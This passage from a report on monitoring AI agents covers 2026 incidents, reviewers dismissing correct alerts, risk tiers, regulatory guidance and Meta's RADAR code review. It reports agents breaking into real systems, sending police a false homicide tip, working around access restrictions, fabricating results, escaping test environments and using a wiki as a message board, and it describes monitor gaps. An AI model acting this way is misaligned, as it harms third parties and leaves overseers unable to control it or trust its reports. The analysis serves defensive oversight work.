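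An AI monitor could also have recognised from the transcript that the tip was false. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator, so the agent had nothing to match a person against. The agent had also never been on the street it mentioned. A narrow instruction to check whether the agent claims experiences it can't have had would cover this case, but the developer would have to think of that instruction in advance.

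Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other kinds of unintended behaviour, such as working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers all of this much less severe than the break-ins. Even so, it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off access first is sensible because an agent without internet access can't send a false tip, even if every monitor misses the attempt.

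### When people dismiss correct alerts

OpenAI's staff correctly identified the source of the June alert and still let the evaluation continue. Anthropic had a related problem with its training tasks. Its automated monitors flag tasks that reward cheating or that a model can't solve honestly, and people then decide whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

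A high share of false alarms doesn't explain well why people dismissed correct ones in this case, because the problems weren't rare. When Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged over 10% of them for problems and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. If 10% of tasks are flawed, about two thirds of the flags from a monitor with a 5% false positive rate and a 5% miss rate would be correct, compared with less than 2% in the earlier example, where only 1 in 1,000 actions was dangerous. The number of flags waiting for review may have mattered more than the share that were false.

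A wrongly dismissed flag in training could contribute to dangerous behaviour much later. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 flawed tasks and tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Anthropic chose the tasks for their flaws, so a few flawed tasks missed in a normal training run would probably have a much smaller effect.

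Anthropic is making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a flag, and OpenAI similarly now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false. Companies could also have a second person check a random sample of dismissed alerts to measure how often reviewers are wrong, which neither company has published.

### Comparing the causes

The incidents had different causes, so no single improvement would have prevented them all.

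| Incident | When the company intervened or found it | Main problem with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 22 days after the June alert | Staff let a flagged evaluation continue |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about three months later | No live monitor on the runs |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months later | No live monitor, and the first search missed it |
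| False homicide tip | 72 days later | Instructions allowed forms, and no check caught the tip in time |

A more accurate AI monitor would have made little difference by itself in most of these cases, because some runs had no AI monitor and the June alert was already correct. Accuracy mattered most in the replay of the Mythos 5 incident, where the monitor had enough evidence but accepted the agent's claims. Even there, changing the monitor's input raised its flag rate from 1% to 50% without a better model.

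Companies should therefore probably start by finding out which agents no monitor covers, then make sure that someone can stop an agent when an alert arrives. Both are organisational changes, and a company can test them with a planted incident. Broader coverage will produce more alerts, and reviewers could dismiss them more often unless the company adds reviewers or improves its filters.

### What these cases can't show about frequency

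These incidents show that such failures happen, but they don't establish how often. Anthropic's first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to agents in general, because the models were carrying out hacking exercises without their usual safeguards. It is also unreliable for those exercises, because the search missed the fourth incident and all four came from environments that one outside partner had built.

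The number also depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic counts four runs that attacked the same company as one incident, and the attack on Hugging Face also counts as one, though it involved hundreds of agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, including escapes from test environments, fabricated results and actions that users didn't want. Nobody can turn this count into a rate without knowing how many sessions the developers ran and how thoroughly they searched them.

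More cases appeared once people started looking. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare companies. Disclosure is also incomplete. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company hadn't answered when asked how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

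These cases can't show what share of attempts a monitor misses, because companies tend to publish an incident when something has gone wrong and rarely describe the attempts that a monitor blocked. The four break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face would be a third of all similar attempts if monitors had stopped 10 others, but only about 0.05% if they had stopped 10,000.

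## Matching monitoring to the risk of a task

The agents in the 2026 incidents had instructions to break into computer systems, so they needed much closer monitoring than an agent that summarises meetings. Most agents fall in between. Checking them all equally closely would take up reviewers' attention with harmless actions, so a company has to decide how much monitoring each task needs.

### Features that set the risk

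The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make a mistake more harmful from factors that make one more likely. The table builds on these factors and adds how clear the instructions are and how fast harm occurs.

| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone can undo the harm | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing a customer | A check before the action |
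| How far harm can spread | One project folder | A service that other systems rely on | A sandbox and limits on volume |
| Data and permissions | Reading public data | Changing customer records | Fewer permissions |
| Untrusted content | Internal documents | Web pages, strangers' emails | Review of what the agent does next |
| Clarity of instructions | "Delete branch X" | "Clean up old branches" | A question to the user |
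| Speed of harm | A code change that waits a day for review | An instant payment | Live monitoring |

The first three features mostly determine how bad a mistake could be. Under the earlier rule, a larger possible loss justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm. Untrusted content and vague instructions make harm more likely, and speed determines whether a later review can still limit the damage.

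Some abilities are riskier together than separately. An agent that reads strangers' messages is fairly safe if it has no private data, and so is one that has private data but can't send anything out. An agent that reads strangers' messages, has private data and can send information out could leak that data to anyone who writes to it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, similarly advises against letting an agent work autonomously when it combines certain risky capabilities in one session.

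It usually makes more sense to assign these risk levels to actions than to whole agents. A coding agent might take 500 harmless actions and one that deletes a shared branch, and only the deletion needs a person's attention.

### What official guidance asks for

The main US and UK guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it jointly with the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and agencies in Canada and New Zealand.

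The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system, opening an outgoing network connection or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

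Two of these recommendations need care. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard if they run on similar models, because such models tend to make the same mistakes. Coding agents also connect to the internet constantly, so a person who had to approve every outgoing connection would soon stop reading the requests. OpenAI handles this by letting Codex reach expected websites, blocking some others, and requiring approval only for unfamiliar ones.

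IMDA also wants human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and before unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should deny it. IMDA prefers fixed rules to prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions, and favors AI checks where a rule would be hard to write. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require pausing the agent until a person has reviewed them.

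IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they approve everything. As with Claude Code's approval rate, a low rate could also mean that almost every request was harmless. Planting a few dangerous requests would show which explanation is right.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The NCSC published interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents with AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For higher-risk agents, it recommends sandboxes, real-time monitoring, a named person in charge and a way to halt the agent immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance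 on Securing Agentic AI Use* covers earlier guidance, in which the NCSC said that an organisation isn't ready to deploy an agent it can't understand, monitor or contain.

All of this guidance deals directly with agents. It covers which checks to have but not how accurate they must be, so a company could follow it and still use a monitor that misses most dangerous actions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding but has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission says the existing rules cover them, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*.

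The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, and must also monitor how it works and keep the logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires developers to keep collecting data on the system's performance after they release it. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on this duty among the documents the Commission still had to publish in July.

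Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

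These categories depend mainly on a system's purpose rather than the damage it could do. An agent that screens job applications is probably high-risk, while one that maintains an online shop's database probably isn't, even if it could delete every order. A company therefore can't use the Act's categories in place of its own risk assessment. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, human oversight alone can't exempt a system from the high-risk class.

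It is still unclear how the oversight duties should work for agents. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* calls for technical standards that state this explicitly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning could teach an agent to evade oversight. It also discusses limiting an agent's permissions outside the model, as a scripted check or sandbox does.

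### Anthropic's requirements for outside testers

Anthropic's rules for outside testers are more specific. After its agents reached real systems during evaluations, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

Every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Testers should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the agent has no internet access may be wrong. A live monitor, either an AI model or a set of rules, receives the same scope and reads the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

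Before testing, testers should confirm that the sandbox has no internet access and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, since an agent that can't finish a task may look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did in ExploitGym.

Stating a task's scope would also help with ordinary work. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a reviewer that has to infer which branches the user meant will often guess wrong. With a list of those branches, even a simple script can check each deletion. Someone has to write the list, so this suits repeated or high-stakes tasks better than quick requests.

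### Risk tiers in use

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. In the lowest tier, which covers 60% of requests, the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. In the middle tier, which covers 30%, an engineer approves each fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

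The lowest tier includes password resets and requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible. That seems too optimistic, because the company can withdraw access from an impostor but can't take back what the impostor has already read. Asking the user to confirm the request doesn't help either, since the impostor would be the one confirming it. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates.

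Meta uses tiers on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes can skip human review. It reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them (62%) to the company's shared code.

RADAR's requirements depend on where a change comes from. When a fixed script rewrites code mechanically, people approve the script once, and its changes then skip individual AI review. An AI agent that works from reusable instructions faces stricter conditions:

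- The instructions need a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reversals.
- A daily cap, from 10 to 2,000 changes, limits how many can land.
- A statistical model must rank the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
- An AI reviewer must find no warning signs and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Changes that pass still wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them. For code that people write, the default threshold is stricter, at the safest 5%.

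Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents one fiftieth as often as other changes, and programmers reversed them a third as often. This doesn't prove that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble.

An example from the paper shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose the statistical model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The flagged changes cause incidents at 0.60/0.10 = 6 times the average rate, and the rest at 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44 times the average rate. The rates differ by a factor of 13.5 even if the same people review both groups equally well. RADAR usually selects more strictly than this and excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain most or all of the fiftyfold difference.

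A footnote in the paper is more relevant to the quality of review. Meta's experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That suggests RADAR did no worse on these changes than human reviewers would have, but not that it did better.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign changes to the two kinds of review. For a fair comparison, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to people. If one eligible change in 10,000 caused an incident, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 changes in each half. Reversals are probably more common than incidents, so comparing reversal rates would take fewer changes.

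Meta reports no loss of safety after loosening the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. This evidence has a similar weakness, because Meta doesn't publish separate incident rates for before and after.

### Three tasks and their checks

The table proposes a set of checks for three common tasks.

| | Editing version-controlled code | Answering strangers' email | Changing a production database |
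|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted blocks | Writing outside the project, unknown websites, rewriting shared history | New recipients, attachments, other customers' records | Anything except the approved change, or too many altered rows |
| Live AI review | Actions that leave the sandbox, edits to server settings | Every draft reply | The proposed change and its effects on a copy |
| After-the-fact review | The finished change, before it joins the shared code | A random sample and all complaints | The result, compared with the rehearsal |
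| Human approval | Changes to sensitive code | Refunds, promises, unusual requests | Every change |

**Editing code.** Most mistakes in version-controlled code are easy to undo and do little harm until they're merged into the shared code. Reviewing each edit live would cause delay for little benefit. Reviewing the finished change is more useful because the reviewer can read the code as a whole and run tests. A person should also read changes to sensitive parts, such as logins and payments. Once a company has enough experience with a type of change, it could let the safest ones through automatically, as Meta does.

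There are two exceptions. Version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, so a script should save a copy before the agent starts. Edits to project files that control production servers need live review, which Claude Code's auto mode doesn't provide.

Answering customer email has almost every feature that raises risk. The agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can't take back a sent message. A rule that lets it reply only to the sender would stop it from forwarding data to someone else, but wouldn't help if the sender is the attacker. The most important scripted check therefore limits what the agent can read. Ordinary code should confirm who the customer is and then load only that customer's record.

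IMDA describes an agent that Stability Solutions, a data company, set up to answer questions from the public. Employees vet each message before the agent receives it, and the agent works from a specially prepared set of data. The limited data is probably the stronger protection, because people often miss manipulation, and an attack that gets past them can still reach only that data.

An AI monitor should check every draft before it goes out. It should judge the draft itself rather than the apparent purpose of the conversation, because judging the latest action worked far better against prompt injection in the Oxford comparison. Holding each reply for ten minutes would give the monitor time to check it and let staff cancel a bad batch.

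People can't approve every reply an agent writes, because at 33 seconds each, 1,000 replies a day would take more than nine hours. If only 5% involve refunds, promises or unusual requests, approving just those takes under half an hour. In the EU, the agent must also disclose that it is an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's guidance lists agents as an example, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*.

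**Changing a database.** A single command can alter millions of records in seconds, and other systems may act on the new data before anyone notices. These changes are usually rare enough for a person to approve each one. The agent should normally have permission only to read the database. To make a change, it writes a script and runs it on a recent copy, and an AI reviewer compares the effects with the request. If a person who knows the database then approves that exact script, the agent receives a password that soon expires. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions.

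The script can include its own limit. Suppose the rehearsal changed 480 rows:

```
start a transaction
move customers whose trial has ended to the basic plan
if more than 500 rows changed:
    undo everything
otherwise:
    save the changes
```

A transaction is a group of changes that the database saves either completely or not at all. The limit would catch a missing condition that moved every customer to the basic plan. It wouldn't catch a script that changed the wrong 480 customers, so the approver should also check a few of the affected records. The company should keep a tested backup too, because it can't undo a transaction this way after saving it.

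Some companies may prefer to have the agent write the script and a person run it. This takes little work when changes are rare, and it prevents a hijacked agent from accessing the database.

### Small risks add up

Light checks on low-risk actions can let through a lot of harm in total. Suppose a company's agents take a million low-risk actions a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $50 of damage, for an expected loss of $500 a day. If they also make ten database changes a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, the expected loss from those changes is $200 a day.

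The low-risk actions need very cheap checks, such as rules, along with regular audits to find causes of damage that the company can fix once. A perfect check would save an average of $0.0005 on a low-risk action, compared with $20 on a database change. An AI review that cost one cent per low-risk action would cost $10,000 a day to prevent $500 of damage.

Audits work well for common problems. If a problem affects 1% of sessions, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one case, but only an 18% chance if the problem affects 0.1%. Reviewers have to rely on complaints and automatic searches to find the rarer problems.

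Errors can also repeat, as when one faulty instruction produces thousands of faulty changes. Meta limits this with daily caps on changes. If a fault takes three days to appear, a cap of 2,000 changes a day allows up to 6,000 faulty changes, while a cap of 10 allows up to 30. It makes sense to start with a low cap and raise it as the track record grows.

### Risk can rise during a task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly. The agent starts by reading code, which needs almost no monitoring. It then opens a bug report written by a stranger, which could contain planted instructions. It finds the password for the live database in a settings file and proposes changing the database to speed up the page. The task now involves changing a live database, but a system that set the risk tier at the start would still treat it as reading code.

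The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls that stop agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones on their own. Ordinary code can do this by raising the tier whenever the agent reads untrusted content, obtains a password or reaches a new system. As with the earlier rule that tracked whether the agent had read a confidential file, the tier should rise automatically and fall only when a person approves the change or a new session starts without the risky material.

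Long sessions would then tend to end up in the highest tier, where every action needs close review. A company can avoid some of this by splitting the work. One agent could diagnose the slow page with read-only access, and a separate session could make the change after a person approves a short proposal.

Earlier approvals can also become outdated. IMDA reports that Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can ask for approval again if a command resembles one the user has approved but adds something suspicious, such as writing an unexpected file.

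Any tier system can also put a dangerous action in a tier without review, where even a perfect reviewer would never receive it.

### When users switch checks off

A strict check doesn't protect users who turn it off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. Suppose a strict check misses 5% of dangerous actions but 40% of users disable it, while a lighter one misses 15% and 5% of users disable it. If users who disable a check face dangerous actions at the same rate as those who keep it, 43% of dangerous actions go uncaught with the strict check and 19% with the lighter one.

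A company can prevent this by locking the settings. OpenAI sets requirements for Codex that its employees can't override, such as keeping the agent in a sandbox. But if locked checks are too annoying, employees may move to a tool that the company doesn't monitor. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting routine actions run without interruption.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, also loosened its checks after seeing how people used coding agents. According to IMDA, it first gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems. It later let users choose sandboxes in which agents can run some commands without approval, so that people would have fewer to approve.

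Usage records can show which checks to loosen. OpenAI tracks how often its network restrictions block Codex or interrupt the user to find settings that need adjusting. If an approval prompt interrupts hundreds of people a day and almost never stops anything dangerous, a sandbox or an allowlist would probably work better.
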